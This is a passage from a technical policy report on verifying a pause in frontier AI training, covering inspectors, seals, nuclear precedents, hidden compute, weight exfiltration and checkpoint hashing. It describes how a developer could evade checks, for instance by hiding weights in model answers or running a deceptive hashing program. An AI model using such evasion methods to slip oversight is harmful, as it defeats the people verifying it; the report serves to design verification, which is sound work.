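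The plan assumes that states will inspect all the relevant hardware in each other's data centres and then monitor it continuously, which is a lot to ask at a military site. It also needs a shared data centre that can keep information secret from the states that built it, and Harack and colleagues list a roadmap to one as a subject for research. They say that the network version leaves many questions about difficulty, cost and time unanswered, and that without political will AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. Under their first pessimistic assumption, that small sites can train large models, the hardware would have to go into small sites as well.

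Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect determined states could get around both on-chip and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

The prototypes so far are small. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, and other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two firms have made prototypes of physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026.

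Amodo describes the most complete pilot in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The company says it is building a system that combines taps with *DiFR* re-runs on one rack of H200 chips. The post also covers Lucid Computing, a start-up that says it has fitted test equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to attack it. According to the post, that team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These are the companies' own claims, and the post gives no figures for how much hidden work either system catches or how often it raises false alarms.

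## Inspectors, seals and cameras at the data centre

Most tools for checking a working cluster are still prototypes, so verifying a pause in the near future would depend on keeping the data centre idle and having people inside it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors therefore leave seals, cameras and meters to cover the hours between visits.

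The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without tools. But inspectors can count equipment, seal it, and collect evidence before the developer handles it.

### What inspectors can do on site

Inspectors count the chips to check the developer's declaration. They compare the serial number on each server with the developer's list and the sellers' records. The reference cluster has 2,048 servers in 512 racks, so at two minutes per rack, four inspectors could scan them all in about four and a quarter hours. The most worrying result during a hold is a missing server, because it may be training somewhere else. A hidden job on 1% of the cluster's chips would need 21 servers, which fill just over five racks.

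Labels alone are weak evidence, since someone can move them to broken servers or empty cases. Inspectors should open a random sample of servers and read the numbers on the chips. If 1% of the servers are fakes, opening 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, opening them takes about 100 hours, or three days for four teams working normal shifts. Inspectors can also switch on a few servers and time them on a short task, which a dead chip can't run.

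In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use "end-location verification" to mean checking whether chips are still in their authorized locations. They write about US export controls, but they think the near-term methods they examine could be in use within about a year and could also help monitor international agreements.

A seal is a tag or loop that nobody can open without leaving a visible trace or, in electronic versions, a time-stamped record. It is too weak to keep a determined engineer out, and its purpose is to show that someone has opened it. At a data centre, inspectors could put seals in three places:

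- **Power feeds.** The inspectors switch off the breaker for each rack and seal it in that position. If the evaluators use 1,600 chips, those take up 50 racks, which leaves 462 breakers to seal. A rack without electricity can't train, so any power reading from it is suspicious.
- **Network switches.** With the switches between groups of chips sealed off, anyone who restored the power could use the groups only separately.
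- **Storage.** Seals on the cabinets and their network connections would reveal later access to the checkpoint. They reveal nothing about copies made before the inspectors arrived.

Inspectors should install the meters themselves, or at least watch the installation, because the idle test depends on readings that the developer can't falsify. Cameras should be at the doors, the loading bay and the sealed equipment, pointing away from screens. They are good at recording the movement of bulky things such as servers, but nearly useless against someone who leaves with the weights on a portable drive.

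Inspectors should also run the hashing program themselves, to make sure it reads the weights from the chips' memory and not from a decoy file.

Talking to staff needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes in their six layers of verification and think both could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well they work. Interviews fail if the people involved can lie convincingly, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

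A hidden run might involve very few people, since the reference run rarely needed engineers to step in. Inspectors would probably learn more from questions about routine details than from asking whether anyone cheated. They could ask several people separately who was on call the night the run stopped, or which machines received new drives that week, and compare the answers with the logs.

### A two-week hold from the first day to the last

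The inspectors have to be in the building before the run stops, because the developer's best chance to swap files or remove servers comes before anyone has recorded them. They install the meters while the cluster is still training, which gives them a full-load reading for each rack. When the last training step ends, the reviewer issues the random number for the commitment, and the inspectors run the hashing program. Once the developer has filed the commitment, engineers switch off automatic restarts and the inspectors seal the storage. The racks then shut down one group at a time, while the inspectors record the drop on each meter and seal the breakers. The inspectors finish the day by scanning the serial numbers and photographing the halls, and they spend most of the next three days opening the sample of servers.

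In the middle of the hold, inspectors look for changes by making short-notice visits to randomly chosen halls, comparing seals with the photographs from the first day, and collecting the camera recordings. Engineers who need to replace a chip announce the work in advance, and an inspector goes with them, breaks the seal, watches the repair and attaches a new seal. The team can also hold interviews at this stage, when it has logs to compare with the answers.

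On the last day, the inspectors check every seal and recount a sample of servers. They also list every hour missing from the meter or camera records, while the people who could explain the gaps are still on site. The two sides then remove the seals together. The inspectors should stay until the cluster has loaded the approved checkpoint, since the seals can't provide evidence about anything that happens after they are removed.

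Keeping two inspectors on site around the clock for two weeks takes 672 hours of work, or about nine people on 40-hour weeks. A smaller team could rely more on cameras and random visits.

### The freeze at Yongbyon, 1994 to 2002

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done similar work at nuclear sites. The most useful precedent is Yongbyon in North Korea, where the agency monitored a freeze on nuclear facilities for eight years. North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994 and froze five facilities in exchange for new power reactors of a different type. The five were a small reactor, a fuel-rod plant, a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and two larger reactors still under construction.

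The IAEA kept inspectors there continuously from November 1994. According to an IAEA report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), three to four inspectors had to be at the site while workers packed the used fuel into containers. Inspectors photographed the facilities for later comparison, made short-notice visits, and received advance notice of maintenance. Cameras and seals covered the main equipment. The two sides agreed that the IAEA would give two weeks' notice of new inspectors so that their visas arrived on time. The whole hold in the example above lasts two weeks, so a hold agreement would need visas issued in advance.

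North Korea wouldn't let the IAEA install monitoring equipment at the nuclear waste tanks or choose where to take samples in the plutonium plant. The operators there also raised new objections to block photographs that had already been agreed. When workers packed the used fuel, the inspectors could confirm that the rods were used fuel but weren't allowed to measure how much plutonium they contained. The IAEA warned that measuring later would be less accurate and might mean opening the containers at significant extra cost.

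Activity outside the freeze was a bigger problem. One building at the fuel plant went on purifying uranium ore concentrate, because that step wasn't under safeguards (the IAEA's system of checks). The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) mentions signs that, before 2001, North Korea had an undeclared ability to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. In October 2002, the US government said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which would offer a route to a bomb without the frozen reactors. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency "never had the complete picture", despite 17 rounds of technical talks.

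The freeze then collapsed within three weeks. On 12 December 2002, after fuel-oil deliveries under the deal were suspended, North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that on 21 December, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the small reactor and disabled surveillance equipment. The next day they did the same at the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, and by 24 December they had reached the fuel and plutonium plants. On 27 December, North Korea told the IAEA that its inspectors should leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

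The inspectors reported the first broken seals the same day, so the monitoring gave prompt warning, but it couldn't delay the restart. According to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016), the reactor was running again in January 2003, and in April North Korea told American officials that it had a nuclear deterrent.

### The limits on Iranian enrichment

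The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is closer to a hold in which other work continues. Iran could keep enriching uranium, but only up to 3.67% and only with 5,060 older centrifuges (the enrichment machines) at its Natanz plant. It could stockpile at most 300 kg of enriched uranium. It moved about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment level, and cameras watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. When Iran exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019, the IAEA confirmed both breaches within days.

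In February 2021, Iran ended the extra access that the 2015 nuclear deal had given inspectors. Under a temporary arrangement, many cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them if the parties restored the deal. They didn't, and in June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under older rules, but the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it later reported that it couldn't restore that knowledge.

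The recordings could have filled much of the gap if Iran had released them. A hold agreement could use the same idea more safely by encrypting the recordings, giving each side half the key, and sending the reviewer a hash every day. The developer could still refuse to hand over its half, but it couldn't edit the recordings without being noticed. The agreement should treat refusal as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation.

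### Continuity of knowledge and how to repair it

Inspectors have continuity of knowledge when they can show that an item they measured has not been swapped, moved or altered at any time since. An inspector who measures a container of plutonium once and then keeps it under seal and camera doesn't need to measure it again. If the seal breaks and the camera stops, the inspector can no longer be certain that the old measurement is correct.

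After the events of December 2002 in North Korea, the IAEA said that re-establishing continuity would require putting back the seals and cameras and measuring the nuclear material again. Inspectors returned only in July 2007, and even then they had limited access to some material. In the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), the agency couldn't draw any conclusions about the country's nuclear activities.

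Physical traces helped fill part of the gap. Corrosion and the poor state of the machines suggested that most of the fuel plant had stood unused since 2002. Operators said they had moved two reactor loads of fuel to the small reactor, which agreed with the IAEA's estimate of the remaining stock. But one production line was still running, and the inspectors couldn't estimate how much it had made in five years.

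A reviewer at a data centre can repair some gaps in the same way. If a seal breaks on the storage cabinet, hashing the checkpoint again shows whether the file is still the approved one. If a door camera fails overnight, recounting the servers in the morning shows whether any are missing. Neither check shows that the developer did nothing in the meantime. An engineer may have copied the file without changing it, or removed servers and returned them before the recount.

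Unlike copying a checkpoint, stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, so a careful new measurement can reveal the theft. A reviewer checking that nobody trained during the hold often can't fill a gap in the evidence and can only put an upper limit on the training it could have hidden. If all the meters at the reference cluster failed for ten hours, the declared chips could have completed at most about 0.6% of the whole run. The reviewer can't set such a limit for checkpoint copies that left the building, because they could be run on chips the developer never declared.

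### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Large AI data centres, like nuclear plants, stay in one place, need a great deal of power and cooling, and contain equipment that inspectors can count. Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because they are physical.

A data centre can restart much faster than a nuclear reactor. In December 2002, North Korea told the inspectors that its reactor would be running in one to two months, whereas engineers who cut the seals on a rack could restore power in minutes. If the reference cluster had resumed full training when North Korea broke the first seal at Yongbyon, it would have completed about 15% of its run by the day the last inspectors were due to leave. Inspectors can get more warning of a restart by removing parts. For example, they could remove the modules that connect the network cables to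 the switches and lock them in a sealed store elsewhere, so that a restart would need new parts or a visible raid on the store.

Chips also have many more uses than a plutonium plant. At Yongbyon, inspectors mostly needed to confirm that production lines were idle. At a data centre that keeps serving customers, they need to know what each machine is calculating, which seals and cameras can't show. On-site methods therefore work best when the hold leaves the cluster idle. If the developer keeps serving customers, running that work in separate halls would let inspectors seal the rest.

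Even in the nuclear case, cameras and seals weren't enough on their own. In 1993 and 1994, North Korea wanted to limit inspectors to maintaining "continuity of safeguards". The IAEA replied that its checks were parts of one system, and many of them needed regular visits.

### How much assurance is worth how much secrecy

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. According to an article in the online security policy magazine War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical calculation. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection might settle the question, but it was also an opportunity to spy. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept. They failed to agree, for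 other reasons as well, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

A calculation can at least show what the two numbers would mean for a hold. Suppose a breach lasts two days of a 14-day hold and leaves no trace afterwards. If inspectors make *k* visits on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one falls during the breach is

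1 − (12/14)^k

Three visits give 37%, and seven give 66%. Cameras and meters running between visits would raise both figures, but they would also record more about the site, which is the developer's main worry.

The article's central claim is that solving one part of the verification problem can make another part worse. Better analysis of readings can detect more cheating, but it can also expose more secrets. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and fault records might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready. The developer also has to consider what future AI systems might find in stored records. Limiting the records leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more inspections.

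The article contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other buildings, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It places AI clusters between the two because they are visible industrial sites that can serve companies, spies and armies at once.

Inspecting an idle cluster exposes less than inspecting a running one, because readings from racks without power reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods. Most of the exposure comes on the first and last days, when inspectors see the network layout, the number of chips and which hardware has failed. Full-load readings for each rack are useful to the reviewer, but they also help a rival estimate how efficiently the cluster runs. The inspectors could keep these readings in a sealed file and open it only if a later reading raises suspicion.

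Managed access is one reply to the secrecy objection. The inspected side may hide things that inspectors don't need to see, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter instead of opening them all. A data centre operator could cover screens and the labels of unrelated customers, and escort inspectors along agreed routes. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also leave less to cover.

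The *War on the Rocks* article says the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore secrets, and that the design should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. It calls this "filterability" and says that whether it would work against a hostile state remains conjecture.

Some of the evidence can come from cryptography. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes methods that let one side run agreed code on its private data and show the other side the result, with proof that the code and data were the right ones. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly writes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing weights or data. These methods protect what is on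 the computers, but they don't hide the building's size or number of chips from someone walking through it.

Jointly built equipment addresses the worry that one side's meters and cameras might contain hidden features. The two sides could agree on a design and build 20 copies, and each side could pick five at random to take apart. If one copy contained a hidden transmitter, the side looking for it would have a 25% chance of picking it. With five such copies, its chance of picking at least one would be 81%. Baker and colleagues still list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers have to develop or find. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that verification research may be suitable for such joint work.

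In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers recommend turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification) and ways to research them that both countries could trust. They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

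*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification proposals, warns that legal and commercial obstacles or concerns about sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. For example, a government may reject an agreement, however good the meters are, because it won't admit foreign inspectors to a data centre it shares with its armed forces.

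## Looking for training continued on undeclared computers

Checks on the declared cluster can't show whether a copy of the checkpoint is training in another building. The developer would have to get the weights out of the data centre and have enough undeclared chips elsewhere to train on. The reviewer can look for traces of both, but has a better chance of finding the chips.

### Moving the weights out

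The main obstacle to moving the weights is their size. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US policy institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, as people can with an algorithm.

Limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying of a model's weights out of a data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic uses them in ASL-3, one of its security standards. A leak of 5 kilobits per second would need over three years to carry a model with 70 billion weights, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At that rate, the reference run's 810 GB would take about 41 years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings with strict internal partitions and one-way data links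 (data diodes), and concludes that operators could build them today with proven technology.

No operator can completely close off a server that answers questions, because the answers have to leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request, but the developer could still hide data in the answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test for such hidden data that a monitor can apply after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught every sender that ignored the random seed the server was supposed to use. Some senders that accounted for the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 answers.

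At 0.03 bits per token and about a million tokens per second, the whole reference cluster would need nearly seven years to send the weights but only three days to send a 1 GB adapter. Cankaya and colleagues estimated 23 days for the weights, but they assumed a much higher leak rate per chip. The time therefore depends heavily on how fast the chips generate tokens and how strict the check is.

Most of this work aims to stop thieves and assumes that the developer wants to keep the weights in. During a hold, the developer may be the one copying them out, and it controls physical access, the network and the logs. The reviewer would therefore have to own the equipment that limits traffic, or at least inspect it. The limits have to be in place throughout the run, because a checkpoint copied the day before the run stops is only about 1.5% of the run behind.

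Network limits don't stop someone from taking a checkpoint off site on a portable drive. Inspectors can list every storage drive by serial number, look for missing ones, and compare the storage logs with the checkpoints the run was due to save. But an engineer could bring in an unlisted drive, copy a checkpoint onto it and take it home. Reviewers should assume that a determined developer can get a copy out.

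### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that, without active concealment, outsiders can find most hidden sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined computing speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100s). The estimate rests mainly on cooling. A site of that size gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look odd in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers like those used by hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

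A test of an automatic classifier of satellite images supports this estimate. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure rests on this single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Others who work with satellite images are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings with no clear signs outside. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research group Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up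 to significant computing power.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared training. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. The developer could generate its own electricity, and a utility in a rival state might not share its records.

Sales records let investigators search for chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the bound is very loose because a million chips would fill 61 clusters the size of the reference cluster.

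Smuggling can keep many chips out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, cites one reported order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Four such orders would nearly fill a 10,000-chip site. A registry of only new chips would miss all of these, so a hold agreement would also need a census of existing chips.

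Active concealment makes the 10,000 figure much less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say the effects of concealment are poorly studied.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a training cluster of 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, since subsea cables already carry far more than the 150 MW or so that the cluster would need. Repairs would be the main problem, because someone has to reseat connectors and clean optical fibres by hand throughout a large run. Heat from a working site would probably show at the surface only in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to spot, because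 the sealed hulls come from a few known shipyards and only about 60 ships lay subsea cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places.

People may notice clusters that satellites miss. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests protecting whistleblowers, requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales, and keeping a map of known clusters and their owners. It warns that regulators have power only within their jurisdiction, and that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Reporting rules also don't cover clusters below their threshold. A US executive order in force from 2023 to 2025 set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. The owner of the reference cluster, which is about a sixth of that size, would not have had to report it.

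### What hidden chips could do in a 30-day hold

If the hidden chips ran as efficiently as Meta's did, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, or 27% of the reference run. If the declared run were paused at its midpoint for those 30 days, a secret copy could therefore be 77% complete when the pause ended, trained at a site near the limit of what satellites can detect.

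| Hidden H100s | Power | Outward sign | Progress on the reference run in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Large halls, substations, rows of cooling equipment | The whole run in 11 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 0.27% |

In the last row, 0.27% of the reference run is about 43 billion tokens, which is little for pre-training but four times the large fine-tuning set described earlier. A hundred chips have 8 TB of memory, enough for the full training state. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical limit on training after the pre-training phase, at 10^23 operations. About 100 H100s would reach that limit in a month, but outsiders can be expected to find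 only sites about a hundred times larger.

RL falls between the two. In 30 days, 1,000 hidden chips could generate and train on over 100 billion tokens of attempts at tasks. How much the model would improve depends on the tasks and the grading, so it can't be estimated from the number of chips alone. The developer would need to take the tasks and grading programs out of the data centre along with the weights, but they are usually much smaller than the weights.

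### Jobs split across cloud accounts

A developer without a secret data center could rent chips from cloud companies and divide the work so that no single job looks large. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into small amounts to avoid reporting rules. The developer could run the pieces one after another, passing along the partly trained weights, or run them side by side and combine the results periodically. It could also disguise a training job as another kind of work, such as a weather simulation.

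The proposed method uses data that cloud companies mostly collect already. For each job, the company compares the total operations, the operations per second and the data rate between servers with set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The method then adds up each customer's training and possible training jobs that ran in sequence, as well as those that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a total crosses the legal limit, an inspector investigates the customer. Disguising a job doesn't lower the totals, because it can only add activity.

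Seferis and Fist analysed the method on paper but didn't test it on real cloud records. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies share reports of large jobs. It also requires knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. A developer working through shell companies would defeat it unless the cloud companies' identity checks found the connection, and a government could tell its own cloud companies not to report.

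A hold would also need lower thresholds for flagging jobs. Seferis and Fist, who want to prevent a developer from training a frontier model within 18 months, suggest flagging individual jobs from 10^24 operations where the legal limit is 10^26. About 1,000 H100s would take a month to reach 10^24, so smaller continuations of a held model might be flagged only for their speed or data rate.

The only case Seferis and Fist say they can't detect is parallel training in which the pieces exchange almost no data. They thought it was unlikely to work for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cite used models with at most a billion weights.

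### Training spread over several sites

Larger experiments have followed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2026 model with about 72 billion weights, trained over the internet by groups of chips that only occasionally exchanged compressed results. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do this way if every site had at most 16 H100-equivalents, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration. Rahman estimates that sites this small could together exceed every existing or proposed limit on training operations. At 10^25 operations, the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster.

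The threat to a short hold is smaller. For a run the size of the reference run, the simulator gives a hardware cost of about $441 million and a training time of about two years, so 30 days of hidden training would complete only about 4% of the run. The reference model also wouldn't fit on sites that small during training, and splitting it between them would reduce efficiency further. A developer continuing a held run can't switch to a smaller model to suit its hidden chips.

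Somewhat larger sites are a more realistic worry. Two sites of 5,000 H100s would together match one site of 10,000, apart from some loss to slow links between them, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that each would draw only about 6 MW. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of data centres. Because the 10,000 figure describes a single site, a reviewer can't treat it as the most computing power that could be hidden.

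Rahman expects a chip registry with location checks to work well against companies and moderately well against states, but expects internet traffic monitoring to barely work against either. Whistleblower programmes would work well against companies, because installing and repairing equipment at hundreds of small sites takes many people, but poorly against states. Rahman also proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because some older chips combine a lot of memory with modest speed. This rule would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by about half.

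These estimates are uncertain because Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, and the largest real run of this kind used about 1/80 of the reference run's operations. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty the study tests and proposes to amend.

### Large fleets and falling thresholds

Supporters of a pause argue that the most worrying runs are too large to hide. In a 2026 commentary in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley write that training well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheater would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* also concludes that a pause looks enforceable as long as a run needs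 more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Sceptics reply that the number of chips needed keeps falling. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in about two years, and the site could use chillers like a hospital's instead of cooling towers. If a treaty also slowed research so that efficiency improved by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, the same drop would take nearly six years. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by using more computing on each answer, for instance by sampling many attempts. The Berkeley professors partly agree, saying that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, and that a pause might not last without a thorough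 census of existing chips.

Falling thresholds are a bigger problem for a permanent pause than for a hold of a few weeks, because algorithms improve little in that time. The size of current runs also helps the reviewer, because 10,000 hidden H100s would add less than 3% in 30 days to a run ten times the size of the reference run. Size does not help against hidden fine-tuning, which a few servers can do however large the original run was. A developer that wanted to sell the fine-tuned model would have to bring it back into the declared run, where replaying the training could expose it, but a developer that used the model only in secret would avoid that check.

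## Checking that the restarted run loads the approved checkpoint

If a developer secretly trains a copy of the model during the pause, the copy helps the declared project only if the developer can bring it into the declared run, and the easiest time to do that is at the restart. The approved checkpoint is still a set of files in storage at that point, and before training resumes, software has to read the files, distribute their contents across thousands of chips and sometimes convert them to another format. Fraud or error can change the model at any of these steps.

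### From the stored file to the first update

The developer could replace the approved file in storage with another of the same name and size. A similar substitution can happen by accident. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models change during training, used Pythia, a public series of models made for such research. Two versions of the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model had different labels but identical weights. Checking file sizes and loading the files would not have revealed the mistake, but hashing the contents did.

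Training runs differ in how they load a checkpoint onto the chips. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster that trains many identical copies of the model in parallel. At a restart, the machines holding one copy read the checkpoint and broadcast it to the rest, so a change on those few machines would reach the whole cluster. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), each chip read its own piece of the checkpoint, which gives a cheating developer many more places to substitute other data.

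Conversion can damage a model without any error message. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a case in which loading gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, swapped the rows and columns of some matrices. The matrices were square, so checking their shapes could not reveal the swap. Training started at a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 17.08, compared with 1.48 after a correct load. The loss then fell as in a healthy run, so engineers who looked only at the trend would have missed the fault.

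Even if the chips hold exactly the approved state, the training program could overwrite it before or during the first update, so the reviewer needs a check at each stage.

### Hashing the file again with a fresh random number

The reviewer first repeats the hash from the day the run stopped. The developer supplies the files and salts on the machine that both sides control, and the program recalculates the commitment. Rereading the 62 TB of training text would take about five and a half hours over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, far longer than rereading the weights and optimizer state, so the two sides should reread the text before the hold ends.

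If the developer's own machine does the hashing, the old value is worthless as an answer. The developer has known it since the run stopped and could return it without opening the file. The reviewer should instead send a new random number *R* and ask for

H(R ‖ m)

where *m* is the data. Nobody can calculate this value in advance, and anyone who calculates it needs the complete data. *Training Witnesses* also uses a single-use random number in its proofs.

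The random number *R* has to come before the data in the hash input. If *R* came at the end, the developer could save SHA-256's short intermediate result for the approved file, delete the file, and still answer every challenge correctly. To let many machines hash the file in parallel, the program can put *R* at the start of each 1 GB piece, along with the piece's position.

The reviewer also has to know the right answer without holding the weights. A sealed copy can provide it, if the two sides kept one. Otherwise, on the day the run stops, the jointly controlled machine can draw 50 random numbers, hash the state with each, and give the reviewer the list of numbers and hashes. The list is 3.2 KB, too small to leak a useful part of the weights. Computing it takes about eight hours at the faster of the hashing speeds given earlier. Each entry works only once, and the developer must not see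 the numbers before the reviewer uses them.

A correct answer shows that some machine had the approved data after the challenge arrived, but not that the training cluster loaded it.

### Hashing the state in the chips' memory

The reviewer therefore also needs a hash of what the chips hold after loading and before the first update. Developers already have a reason to build this kind of hashing. In the Laguna runs, the software regularly hashed the weights of every copy of the model to check that they were still identical, mainly to catch faulty chips. The hashes also exposed bugs in the training software.

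The reference cluster had 128 groups of 128 chips. If each group keeps a full training state, each of its 16 servers holds about 250 GB, which takes about 40 seconds to hash at the speed above. All 128 results should match the record. Checking only one group would leave the developer free to load something else on the other 127.

The weak point is the program that reports the hash. A group has enough memory for two training states, so a program written to deceive could hold both, hash the approved state, and then train the unapproved one. Attested chips could show which program is running, if both sides trust the chips.

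Inspectors can get part of the same assurance by physical means. After a hold with the racks switched off, the chips' memory is empty. If the inspectors also disconnect the servers' local drives and allow only the jointly controlled machine to send data to the cluster, there is no obvious way to load an unapproved state. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that more access, such as inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

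The cluster should then run one training step, hash the result and file the hash with the reviewer. The hash commits the developer to a result that someone can later check by rerunning the step, though the hash alone proves nothing. If code overwrote the weights during the update, rerunning the declared step would give a different result.

### Comparing answers to secret prompts

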